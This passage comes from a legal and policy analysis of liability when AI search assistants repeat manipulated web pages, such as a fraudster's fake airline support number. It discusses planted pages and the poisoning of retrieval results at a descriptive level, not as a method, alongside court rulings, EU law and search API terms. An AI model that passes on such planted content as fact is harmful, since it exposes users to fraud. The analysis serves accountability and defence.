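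The shares also depend on the alternatives the developer chose. Suppose it compares engine A with engine C instead of B, and C also ranks the fake page fairly high. With C, the number appears in 30 runs with model M and 9 with N. Of the 31 avoidable points, the engine's share is now (10 + 3) ÷ 2 = 6.5 and the model's is (28 + 21) ÷ 2 = 24.5.

Or suppose the developer keeps engine B but compares M with a weaker model, P, which gives the number in 30 runs with A and 4 with B. The engine's share is then (35 + 26) ÷ 2 = 30.5 of the 36 points, and the model's is (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5. The engine's share of the avoidable error went from 59% to 21% to 85%, although engine A and model M behaved the same throughout. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) reports a similar dependence when dividing credit among search methods, since the best combination often included methods that did worse on their own.

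So the Shapley shares measure contribution relative to particular alternatives, not blame. A search provider would want its engine compared with a poor one, and a developer would want the same for its model. It seems fairer to agree on the alternatives before the test, and to choose ones that the developer could have bought at a similar price when the passenger asked. Even then, the shares leave out the contribution of the fraudster's page, because it is present in all four combinations. Without that page, the number would presumably never have appeared.

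### What defeats a trace

The most basic obstacle is missing logs, because only the companies hold the records a trace needs. The researchers who measured the attribution gap propose that developers log an identifying code and a relevance score for every page a search returns, and keep both attached until the answer is finished. An auditor could then see which pages the model received and ignored. The researchers think Google has less reason than smaller companies to agree, because publishers could use such logs to demand payment.

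Pages and caches also change. Xu and colleagues found support for only 48% of claims in the climate category, largely because weather sites had updated their forecasts before the researchers could copy them. Similarly, if a fraudster deletes a number from a page, a ranking failure could look like something the model made up. Developers can run OpenAI's search tool on stored results only, and they should record that setting because a live rerun may read different pages.

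Answers also vary when nobody has changed anything. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each for two countries. Two answers to the same question had different first items 32% of the time. Even when ChatGPT reported the same query and cited the same sites, its lists did not fully match. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues could not tell whether the search or the model caused the variation. Objective questions got more stable answers than subjective ones, so answers to a question about a phone number may vary less.

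*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, describes each answer as "one draw from a distribution" and finds that smaller communities are less reproducible than larger ones. Answers on obscure subjects, where data voids are common, may therefore be the hardest to reproduce.

Because of this variation, a few clean reruns are weak evidence that nothing went wrong. If the fraudster's number appears in 40% of answers, an engineer who asks three times has a 22% chance of never seeing it. If it appears in 2%, the engineer needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. OpenAI closed the Dark Sourcery report as "not reproducible", which would mean little without knowing how many times it tried.

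Finally, nobody can rerun a search on engine A without knowing which engine it was. Outside tests can suggest which companies supply an assistant's search results, but they rarely show which one ranked a particular page. OpenAI's guide describes how to retrieve the addresses the model consulted, but not a field that names the search provider behind each one. Microsoft, which sells a version of the same tool through its Azure cloud service, names Bing as the source of the results. An airline that buys its chatbot's search there at least knows which company to ask about the ranking.

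## Who the law holds responsible

A careful trace may show that the passenger's number came from a fake help desk that a search engine ranked first, but not whether anyone owes the passenger money. The leading rulings on AI answers have not settled that question for manipulated pages. In most of them, an answer had falsely described the person who sued, and the claim appeared in none of the pages it cited. The passenger, by contrast, lost money by believing an answer that matched its source and did not describe the passenger.

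### The Munich ruling

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews. The judgment, LG München I (2026), explains why Google faces stricter liability for its overviews than for its links.

One of the publishers runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other, GeraMond, publishes books and magazines about technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). In January 2026 that search produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the shop to companies unconnected to the publishers, accused it of luring customers into subscription traps and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that was not about the publishers.

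The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and pointed the lawyers to a web form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview later changed to warn readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious company.

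Google relied on an older German rule that protects search engines. German law distinguishes people who cause a harm themselves from people who merely contribute to a harm that someone else causes. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, placed ordinary search results in the second category. A search engine has to act only after someone points out a specific violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that a search engine usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, and that a general duty to check those pages could endanger search engines, without which people could not make sensible use of the internet. In 2013 the court had ruled that Google was responsible for its autocomplete suggestions, but usually only once it knew of a possible violation.

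The Munich court held that neither precedent covered the overviews and that Google was directly liable. It pointed out that, besides listing results, the overview answered the question in its own words, sorted the accusations under its own headings and added advice. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The court gave most weight to the overview making claims that none of the linked pages made. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies. The publishers could not sue the websites, because the websites had never made the accusations. If Google had been liable only for obvious violations, the publishers might have had nobody to sue.

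The reasons for protecting search engines did not apply either. Google could compare an overview with the pages it drew on without contacting their authors, and the court noted that Google had not done so even after the complaints. People also don't need overviews to use the internet, because ordinary links already make its contents manageable.

Google argued that users know they must check AI answers against the links. The court compared users who don't check to people who read only a newspaper's front page. German courts hold a newspaper responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. Agarwal and Sen found that few people click the links inside overviews, which suggests that the court was right about how people behave.

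Because the claims damaged the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that they were true. It submitted critical customer reviews, but the court did not accept anonymous reviews as sufficient evidence. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

Each violation of the order can cost Google up to €250,000. But the order is interim and awards the publishers no damages. The publishers didn't have to prove that Google was at fault to get the order, but compensation under German tort law normally requires fault. According to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), Google announced in June that it would appeal.

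### A faithful copy of a false page

The court's strongest arguments concerned claims that Google's model had made up. They apply poorly to the passenger's case because the fake number does appear on the linked page, so comparing the answer with its source would show a match. The airline could also, in theory, sue the author of the page, though a fraudster may be impossible to find.

Another part of the judgment still supports liability. Some of the accusations, such as that the shop failed to unlock digital content that customers had paid for, may have come from customer reviews. The court held that Google had made these claims its own as well, because it had used the reviews to write new statements that did not appear in them word for word. Assistants paraphrase nearly everything, so if higher courts agree, a developer could be directly liable when its assistant paraphrases a false page.

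An answer that names its source without endorsing the claim should be easier to defend. The passenger's assistant might have written that a forum post gives this number but the airline's own site does not list it. That would have been a true statement about the post, and it would have warned the passenger.

The court did not decide whether a company has to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained twice. It rejected the idea that Google need act only on obvious violations. A duty that starts with a complaint would work reasonably well for a publisher, whose name stays the same, but much less well against fraud, because a fraudster can publish a new number as soon as the company blocks the old one. The Dark Sourcery researchers reported many fake numbers to Google and OpenAI, but it is uncertain whether a court would count such a report as notice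 of the next number.

The judgment also does not address a developer that buys its search results, since Google ran both the search engine and the model. Most of the reasoning would apply to such a developer, because it offers the assistant, controls the model and can compare the pages or passages it receives with the answer. The search provider that supplied them would probably keep the older protection, because it made other people's pages findable and wrote nothing. Microsoft's Web IQ is a harder case because Microsoft selects passages for a machine to use, although the original author wrote the words.

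If other courts adopt this reasoning, most of the liability would fall on the developer, even when a ranking failure caused the error. That would give developers a good reason to check results, but the search company, which can remove a spam page for everyone, would face less legal pressure to do so.

Other German courts have moved in a similar direction. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists three rulings besides Munich's. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for an overview under competition law, but rejected the application before it. The same month, a Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect reputation, to a false claim generated by xAI's chatbot Grok. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm based a similar duty on the law against unfair competition and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That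 appeal matters more for the long term than Google's, because Google's is in an interim case, and such cases cannot reach that court.

Vetrugno concludes that any company that communicates with the public through a generative system is now responsible for the system's output. That seems too strong. Three of the four rulings came from interim proceedings, and the Munich and Hamburg cases depended largely on claims that a model had fabricated.

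### Section 230 in the United States

Under American law, responsibility for online information depends first on who supplied it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The protection does not cover information that the service created or developed, even in part.

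Search providers have used this defence successfully, including in a case similar to the passenger's. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google*, locksmiths sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo for showing scam locksmiths who pretended to have local addresses. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Section 230 protected the search engines, even though they had converted the scammers' address details into pins on a map. A passenger who sued a search provider only for ranking a fake help desk would probably lose for the same reason.

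Section 230 can protect a search engine even when its excerpt is misleading. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that a Google snippet made him look like a child abuser by running text about one court case into the name of the next. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that Google's automatic trimming of the page was ordinary editorial work, which Section 230 covered.

It is disputed whether Section 230's protection covers answers that a model writes. During the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI falls outside the statute when it generates content rather than just selecting it. The Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have also said it does not cover generative AI. The argument for protection is that a summary that only condenses what websites state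 looks much like a longer snippet, and that a company facing liability for every summary might stop offering useful ones.

The strength of a developer's Section 230 defence should depend heavily on the type of failure. If the model swaps two digits of the airline's real number, no website provided the wrong number, so the developer has little basis for the defence. If the model accurately copies the fraudster's number from a manipulated page, the developer can argue that the fraudster provided the information, so the defence is strongest when the manipulation succeeds.

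The passenger's lawyer could answer that the developer helped to create the deception. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. An assistant may do so if it takes a number from an anonymous post and calls it "the airline's official customer service number", because the model added the word "official". If the fake page already used that word, the lawyer would have to rely on the assistant's choice of source and its failure to mention conflicting results. Courts have usually protected choices about what to display, but in 2024 another appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that the app's recommendations were TikTok's own speech. That ruling would help the passenger if other courts follow it.

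Section 230 may also end fewer cases early than it used to. In *section 230*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon describe an August 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court held that the statute gives a company a defence against liability but not immunity from being sued. Techdirt, which strongly supports Section 230, regards the ruling as a disaster because the law's main benefit for small websites was ending bad cases before they became expensive. A longer case helps someone trying to trace an AI answer, because it is more likely to reach discovery, when each side must hand over evidence that could include the search logs. The ruling concerned social media, so its effect on AI answers is untested.

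### Three American lawsuits

The best-known American cases on AI and defamation concern whether someone received the false statement and took it seriously, and whether the company was at fault. No court has yet ruled in any of them on whether Section 230 covers a generated answer.

*Walters v. OpenAI* began after a journalist asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit and it falsely told him that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. ChatGPT had not read the lawsuit and had warned the journalist that it could not open his link. He checked the claim and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that, given the warnings and other circumstances, a reasonable reader would not have taken the claim as fact, and that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false.

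Google relied on the Walters ruling when the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued it in Delaware. Starbuck complains of 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, including accusations of rape and an invented criminal conviction. He alleges that the tools also invented their sources. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

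Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people, or "actual malice". Because Starbuck is a public figure, he must eventually prove actual malice, which means that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. For the purposes of its motion, Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory. None of its arguments relied on Section 230. Google may still raise the statute later, but an answer with invented accusations and sources would be a poor case for doing so.

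The ruling is weaker than it may look, because a Delaware court decides at this stage only whether a claim is possible. For example, Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. A model's account of its own records is poor evidence, but Adams allowed the allegation because it might be true, and left the parties to test it in discovery. She also declined to consider Google's warnings to users because, unlike the court in the Walters case, she did not yet have evidence of what the warnings contained and who saw them.

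Starbuck's complaints to Google may matter most. He posted about earlier false statements in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received two letters from him in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams found it possible that the people responsible for the AI had read the letters and done nothing, which could help to prove actual malice. In both Munich and Delaware, then, complaining first strengthened the claimant's position. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had previously sued Meta over its chatbot and later dropped the case.

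The case of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is closer to the Munich one. According to *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), from The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, the company alleges that an AI Overview falsely reported that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it. None of the pages the overview cited contained the claim. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the claim. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated total damages of $110 million to $210 million.

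Google tried to move the case from state to federal court, where big companies often prefer to defend themselves, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, Wolf River's case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company can point to customers it lost and appears not to be a public figure, so it would not have to prove actual malice to establish liability. A ruling on whether Google was careless could be the first to consider what checks a developer should run on its summaries.

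### Users who believe a wrong answer

All three American lawsuits, like the Munich case, protect the person an answer is about. The airline might bring such a claim over a fake help desk, perhaps because callers now think the airline cheats them. The passenger needs a different legal basis, and fewer are available.

The best precedent for users is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a dispute about an airline's own chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, although the airline did not allow applications after travel. By a British Columbia tribunal's account, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the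 chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada also pointed out that another page of its site gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning applies easily to a chatbot that searches the web. If an airline's chatbot finds a fraudster's number through Bing and gives it to a customer, the customer has relied on the airline. The airline would have to compensate the customer and then try to recover the money from its suppliers. A passenger who got the number from ChatGPT has no such claim against the airline, because the airline did not offer the assistant or write the answer.

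Publishers have traditionally had much more protection than Air Canada did. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and an American appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. A developer could compare itself with that publisher, but the comparison is imperfect because the publisher didn't write the guide, whereas the developer's model composed the answer for the person who asked. Even so, many American courts are reluctant to compensate people for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness.

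German law is not much more helpful. The tort provision that the Munich court used protects rights such as health, property and reputation, but not a person's money in general. Under the German Civil Code, an adviser is liable for the consequences of advice only if there is a contract, a tort or another legal ground. A user's contract with the developer might provide that ground, so the company's terms matter a great deal to the passenger.

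### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) helps some users who act on a wrong answer. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. The directive defines software as a product, so an assistant very likely counts as one, with its developer as the manufacturer. ChatGPT was released in 2022, but the directive's recitals treat a substantial modification through a software update as a new release. A developer that changes the model behind its assistant in 2027 may bring the assistant under the new rules.

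The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, and the passenger's loss is not among them.

| Harm after a wrong AI answer | Does it count under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Money paid to a fake help desk | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Illness after a wrong medicine dose | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if medically recognised |
| Family photos destroyed by a fake download | Yes, because the data was private |
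| Work files destroyed by the same download | No |
| Contracts lost through a false accusation | No |

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Whether the passenger can recover the money therefore still depends on national law.

Suppose instead that a supplement seller fills the web with pages recommending a dangerous dose, an assistant repeats it, and a user who follows the advice damages their liver. This harm counts, but the user still has to show that the product was defective, not just that the information was wrong. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), a newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's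 recitals keep a version of this limit by stating that information is not a product.

It is unclear whether that limit protects an assistant. A newspaper works the same way whatever its articles contain, but an assistant's main function is to produce answers, and a model that regularly repeats dangerous doses might not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect. Chen and colleagues' finding that some models resist planted recommendations far better than others would help the user's case. But a court could follow *Krone-Verlag* and treat the false dose as mere content.

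### Whether a search feed is a component

The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the whole product defective. A component can be intangible, and can be a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. One example in the recitals is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system.

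A search feed, meaning the results or passages that a provider such as Microsoft sends to an assistant, resembles that traffic data quite closely. Without the feed, the assistant could not answer questions about recent events. The component must also be within the manufacturer's control, which includes services that others supply with the manufacturer's agreement. A licensed feed should pass this test, even though the developer cannot change the provider's ranking.

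The search provider would have good counterarguments. It could cite the rule that information is not a product and argue that it supplied a list of other people's pages. The traffic example weakens that argument, because traffic data is information too. The provider could also argue that one bad page among millions does not make a feed defective. This argument seems stronger, since nobody can expect perfect ranking. An injured user would do better to show a pattern, such as the provider continuing to rank the same dangerous pages highly after other customers had complained. A component's manufacturer also escapes liability if the defect came from the design of the larger product. Microsoft could use this defence against a developer that switched off a filter or had the model read only the first result.

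Google is much less likely to be liable for scraped results. The developer may have agreed to integrate them, but Google never supplied them as a component, and a manufacturer is not liable for a product it did not place on the market or put into service. The scraping company is a more plausible defendant, though it neither wrote nor ranked the pages.

If both companies are liable, the user can claim the whole amount from either. The companies then divide the cost between themselves under their contract or national law. The supplement seller's part in the harm does not reduce what the companies owe the user. A company also cannot use its terms to exclude this liability to an injured person.

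The rules on evidence could matter even more, because users have no access to the logs showing how an answer was produced. Once an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. A developer that deletes its search records would then find it hard to prove that an answer came from somewhere else. So the directive gives developers a financial reason to keep the queries, results and passages behind an answer, at least on subjects such as health.

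### The Digital Services Act

Court cases deal with one answer at a time, usually after the harm, but the Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to look for risks in advance. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. These include assessing and reducing systemic risks from its service and algorithms, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to public security, elections or users' health.

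Fake support lines fit this description well. Fraudulent offers are illegal, and the regulation names consumer protection among the interests a service must consider. It also requires companies to analyse how deliberate manipulation of the service affects the risks. Planted pages seem an obvious example of such manipulation for an assistant that searches the web.

The duty covers risks that come from the functioning of the service, so OpenAI must consider rankings that it does not control. A ranking failure at Microsoft or Google becomes a risk of ChatGPT when ChatGPT repeats the result. OpenAI cannot inspect another company's ranking signals, but it can test its answers to risky questions on each channel, compare how often each supplies fraudulent pages, have the model check some kinds of claim, and drop a supplier that does badly. If Judge Mehta's order eventually gives OpenAI part of Google's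 index, more of the ranking it has to assess will be its own.

Google Search and Bing have had the same duties since 2023. Google's assessment of its ranking and an assistant developer's assessment of that same ranking cover different risks, because Google's duty concerns the risks of its own service. If Google sends altered results to scrapers, no visitor to Google sees them, and Google may not consider them. An assistant's developer has to consider them if they can reach its users.

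The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine is compatible with the Munich court's ruling that an AI Overview is not a mere search result. The Digital Services Act has one set of rules that protects services from liability for other people's content and another that imposes duties on large services. The Munich court held that Google could not use the protection for its own statements. The designation gives OpenAI extra duties but does not establish that ChatGPT's answers qualify for the protection. Even where the protection applies, the Act lets national courts order a company to stop a violation.

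The designation is also relevant to the argument by Çetin and colleagues, from the non-profit AI Forensics, that both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act apply to assistants that search. Applying both laws suits cases of manipulated pages, because neither law covers the whole chain alone. The AI Act sets duties for whoever makes the model, while the Digital Services Act covers the service that combines the model with search results.

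Companies would not normally have to assess the same risk twice under the two laws. Under the AI Act's recitals, if a model is part of a designated search engine, the Digital Services Act's risk assessment normally satisfies the corresponding AI Act duties, unless it misses a significant risk. A more serious objection than duplication is that ChatGPT fits poorly with the Digital Services Act's definition of a search engine as an intermediary that searches, in principle, all websites. Much of what ChatGPT does, such as editing a letter, involves no search, and an assistant that writes its own answers is an unusual intermediary. OpenAI could argue that its duties should cover only the search function, but that would still include the passenger's question.

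The company assesses its own risks, and the outside auditors who check its work each year depend heavily on data it gives them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but the money does not go to the victims. Users can seek compensation under the Act for losses that a breach of its duties caused. The passenger would have to prove that OpenAI's precautions fell short and that better ones would have caught this number. If the answer was given before the new duties began, the passenger would have no claim under them.

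Claude, Perplexity or an airline's own chatbot may use the same search results as ChatGPT, but in the EU their developers have these duties only if the Commission designates the service, which depends largely on its size. Smaller assistants could therefore keep repeating a fake number that OpenAI's precautions now block. The court rulings set no size threshold, so a small developer can still be liable for what its assistant writes.

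## How companies divide responsibility in their terms and policies

Courts have ruled on few cases in which an AI assistant repeated a manipulated page. For now, the companies' terms and policies largely determine who has to keep such pages out of answers and who pays when one gets through. A business that builds an assistant on a grounding API normally accepts the search provider's standard terms. OpenAI and Anthropic may have better terms, because large customers can negotiate. For example, any order form signed by both Brave and the customer overrides Brave's standard terms.

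### Who pays under the API terms

Besides Web IQ, Microsoft sells Grounding with Bing Search, in which a language model reads Bing's results and passes a summary to the buyer's application. Under Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025), buyers outside its enterprise products get it "as is" and "with all faults". Microsoft promises neither accuracy nor completeness, and accepts no liability for harm to people who rely on the output. A buyer can recover only direct losses, up to the amount it paid in the previous 12 months.

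Suppose a small travel agency's chatbot uses this service and gives a customer the fake airline number. If the agency paid Microsoft $500 that year, it can recover at most $500 from Microsoft, however much it has to pay the customer. If the customer sues Microsoft instead, the agency probably has to defend Microsoft and pay any judgment, because buyers agree to cover claims that their use of the service harmed someone. For Web IQ, liability depends on the buyer's general agreement with Microsoft.

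Brave's *Search API Terms of Use* (2026) contain the same 12-month cap and require the buyer to cover claims about its own product's output. Brave also declines to promise that it will correct errors in its results.

Google Cloud, which sells Google's services to businesses, says Google will defend a buyer if someone claims that an unmodified answer from a covered service infringes their intellectual property. The covered services include Grounding with Google Search. Google Cloud offers no similar protection for false answers, such as those a chatbot copies from a fraudster, and warns that its generative services may produce inaccurate output.

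The passenger never agreed to these terms, so they do not limit the passenger's legal claims. But they leave most of the cost with the buyer. A provider that charges less than a cent per search could argue that it can't insure every answer. That is a good argument against unlimited liability, but a weaker one against promising some effort, such as reviewing a reported page within a day.

### What a buyer may do with the results

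The terms also limit how far a developer can check the results.

| | Microsoft Web IQ | Grounding with Google Search | Brave Search API |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer receives | Results or passages for its own model | A finished answer with links | Results, sometimes with generated text |
| May it drop or reorder results? | Yes, when a model writes the answer | No, it gets only the answer and may not edit it | No rule against it |
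| May it add material from elsewhere? | Yes, in the model's answer | Not within Google's answer, unless Google permits it | No clear rule against it |
| How long may it keep the material? | Passages until the request is complete, answers for 30 days in a user's chat history | Answers for two years, for limited purposes | Only as long as the application needs to run |

Microsoft gives developers the most freedom to deal with bad results. If a developer finds the fake help desk among Web IQ's passages, it can discard the page and check the number against another source. But a website that shows people Web IQ's results as an ordinary list may not leave out a result unless the law requires it or Microsoft agrees. The site could still use Web IQ's source controls to exclude the page from later searches.

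When a company uses Grounding with Google Search, Google ranks the pages and writes the answer, so a company that suspects an answer is wrong can do little except withhold it. For example, an airline could presumably program its chatbot to withhold any answer containing a phone number that isn't the airline's.

The storage limits make it hard to trace an error later. Microsoft advertises that Web IQ's buyers can trace an answer back to its evidence, but its terms require them to delete the passages as soon as the request is complete. If the passenger complains a week later, the developer may have only the answer and its links. Microsoft may have more, because it reserves the right to collect the request, its time and the results returned.

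Google keeps queries for up to three days for debugging, without linking them to a buyer or user. Google Cloud says that in February 2026 it reduced what it logs. Brave's *Privacy Policy* limits the storage of API query records to 90 days. Short storage protects privacy, but a fraud victim who complains late may find no record.

The terms seem to restrict safety testing too. For example, Chen and colleagues' comparison of models depended on saved search results. Microsoft bars Web IQ's buyers from storing results this way or using them to evaluate a language model or any other service. Brave has a similar rule, and Google Cloud does not let buyers analyse its answers, except to improve how their applications display them.

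These rules are probably meant to stop buyers from using the results to build rival products. Microsoft can't intend its rule quite literally, since it also offers tools for evaluating Web IQ in a buyer's own application. But a cautious lawyer could read the terms as banning the tests that would reveal whether an assistant repeats fraud. An explicit exception for testing against spam and fraud would remove the doubt.

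### What Google's spam policy covers

Search Engine Land reports that Google's spam policy used to define spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems "into ranking content highly". On 15 May 2026, Google extended the definition to attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Search, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google can rank a violating site lower or remove it from results.

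The fake help desk breaks a more specific rule. Google's examples of fraud include sites that pretend to provide official customer support or give false contact details for a business. It says it uses automated systems to find such pages and keep them out of Search. This doesn't guarantee success, but it is a clearer commitment than anything in the API terms.

Google's policy is less clear about press releases. It prohibits publishing outside material on a respected site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking, but it exempts press release services. This rule may therefore have allowed the $80 press release that made *Get Found* look like a bestseller. Google's rule on paid links could still apply if the release included links meant to improve the book's ranking.

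Anyone can report a site that violates the policy. Google says it uses these reports to improve its spam detection, but it does not promise to review each one, reply or act by a deadline, even when the report comes from an airline whose customers are calling a fraudster. Google does commit to answering "within a short timeframe" when a website in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) appeals a penalty for misusing a site's reputation.

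### Whether a penalty follows the page

If Google or Microsoft catches the fake help desk and penalises it in ordinary search, assistants may still find the page, depending on how they get their results. Much of this is unclear from the companies' documents.

A page removed from Google's search results should also disappear from answers produced with Grounding with Google Search, because Google builds those answers from the same results. But Google's spam policy does not mention the grounding service. Google Cloud also sells Web Grounding for Enterprise, which uses a separate Google Cloud web index, and its terms do not specify whether Google Search penalties apply there.

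Microsoft's position is also uncertain. Microsoft built Web IQ on Bing's index, so a page that Bing deletes should disappear from Web IQ too. But Web IQ scores text differently from Bing, so it might still return a page that Bing has only ranked lower.

Microsoft says Bing has been moving towards ranking pages by meaning and relying less on click records, so that it can find pages those records miss. This could help a small airline's genuine contact page that few people visit, but also a fake page that visitors have learned to avoid.

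Stored copies of a page can remain after a search engine penalizes it, just as Doubao kept citing Liu and colleagues' deleted articles. The bans on storing results help, because a developer that must request fresh results for each question should notice when a page disappears. But an answer in the passenger's chat history will still show the number, and a developer with its own index must find and remove the page itself.

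Scraped results reflect a penalty only if the scraper collected them after Google imposed it. Google has made no commitment to scrapers, since it treats automated queries without permission as a violation of the same spam policy.

Some Google Search penalties don't apply everywhere. When a site misuses its reputation, Google may penalise the pages involved for users outside the European Economic Area. For users inside it, Google doesn't apply the penalty but may rank those pages separately from the rest of the site. An assistant that searches from Ohio might therefore get fewer of these pages in its results than one that searches from Dublin.

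Outsiders could test some of this. Google notifies site owners when a human reviewer penalises their pages. An owner who received a notice could run the same queries through several assistants and grounding services and see which still return the pages.

### The arguments on each side

A search provider can argue that it ranks pages for relevance and never sees the answer an AI assistant writes from them. This argument fits Brave's ordinary search results well, since Brave's public terms don't require developers to report how they used the results, but it doesn't fit Grounding with Google Search, because Google writes the answer.

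Microsoft's Web IQ is an intermediate case. Unless Microsoft waives the rule, buyers must report which results their application used and which citations the user acted on, within 15 minutes of each response. Microsoft therefore does not see the sentence telling the passenger to call the number, but it can learn that an application used the fake help desk's page. Google Cloud, by contrast, forbids buyers to track which links in an answer people click.

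A search provider can also often infer the stakes from the query. A search for an airline's refund phone number suggests that the user is about to call about money. Web IQ already ranks sources differently for health questions, so Microsoft can recognise at least some sensitive subjects.

Developers can argue that they cannot police the whole web. The search consultant Glenn Gabe partly supports this, although he is critical of them. In *AI Search and the growing importance of developing strong core visibility systems*, he points out that Google and Bing have fought spam for decades, while AI search companies have not said what anti-spam systems they run. He also relays the point that most of these companies lack Google's map of links between sites, which helps Google judge authority. Gabe expects developers to build their own indexes and spam defences because a search supplier has too much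 power over them.

OpenAI already has an index, according to Peec, so the argument is weaker for answers that come from that index. OpenAI says ChatGPT's ranking is designed to help users find "reliable, relevant information". Its help page explains how a site can appear in ChatGPT's search results, but not what would get a site removed or how to report a false answer. OpenAI is more precise about some partners. During the 2026 World Cup, ChatGPT could show predictions from the prediction market Kalshi, which OpenAI promised to label "Source: Kalshi". OpenAI could name the search provider behind a phone number in the same way.

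A developer can also check one answer without policing the whole web, because it sees the question, the few pages the model read and the answer, and can tell that a wrong phone number would do harm. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted planted pages without access to any search engine's spam data. But developers can fairly complain that the API terms make it harder for them to keep records and run tests.

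The critics seem right that each company can do a different part of the work. A search provider can connect a fake help desk to hundreds of similar pages, while a developer can check the few pages used for one answer.

### Who should do what

The table lists six duties that cover most of the work, the party that seems better placed to handle each one, and any related commitment in the documents discussed above.

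| Duty | Better-placed party | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Remove spam | Search provider | Google says it tries to keep scam pages out of Search, but the three companies' API terms promise nothing |
| Tell the other company about known manipulation | Search provider for pages, developer for answers | None, though Web IQ's buyers must report which results they used |
| Keep records | Developer, if its contract allows | No minimum period, and the API terms mostly restrict storage |
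| Check high-stakes answers | Developer | None on OpenAI's search help page, though Microsoft advertises better ranking for health |
| Correct errors quickly | Search provider for rankings, developer for stored answers | No deadline, and Brave does not promise to correct errors at all |
| Handle user reports | Developer first, then search provider | Google accepts spam reports but does not promise to act on each one |

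User reports should go to the developer first because users may not know that a search provider was involved. The developer can then find the answer and send the page's address to the provider.

Providers mostly try to exclude dangerous uses through their API terms. Microsoft forbids using Web IQ where its failure could lead to death or serious injury, and Google Cloud bans clinical use of its generative services. Brave warns that its generated results are not meant as medical, legal or financial advice. But a user can still ask a general assistant about a medicine dose, so these clauses protect the search provider without making the answer safer. This leaves the developer to recognise such questions and either run an extra check or decline to answer.

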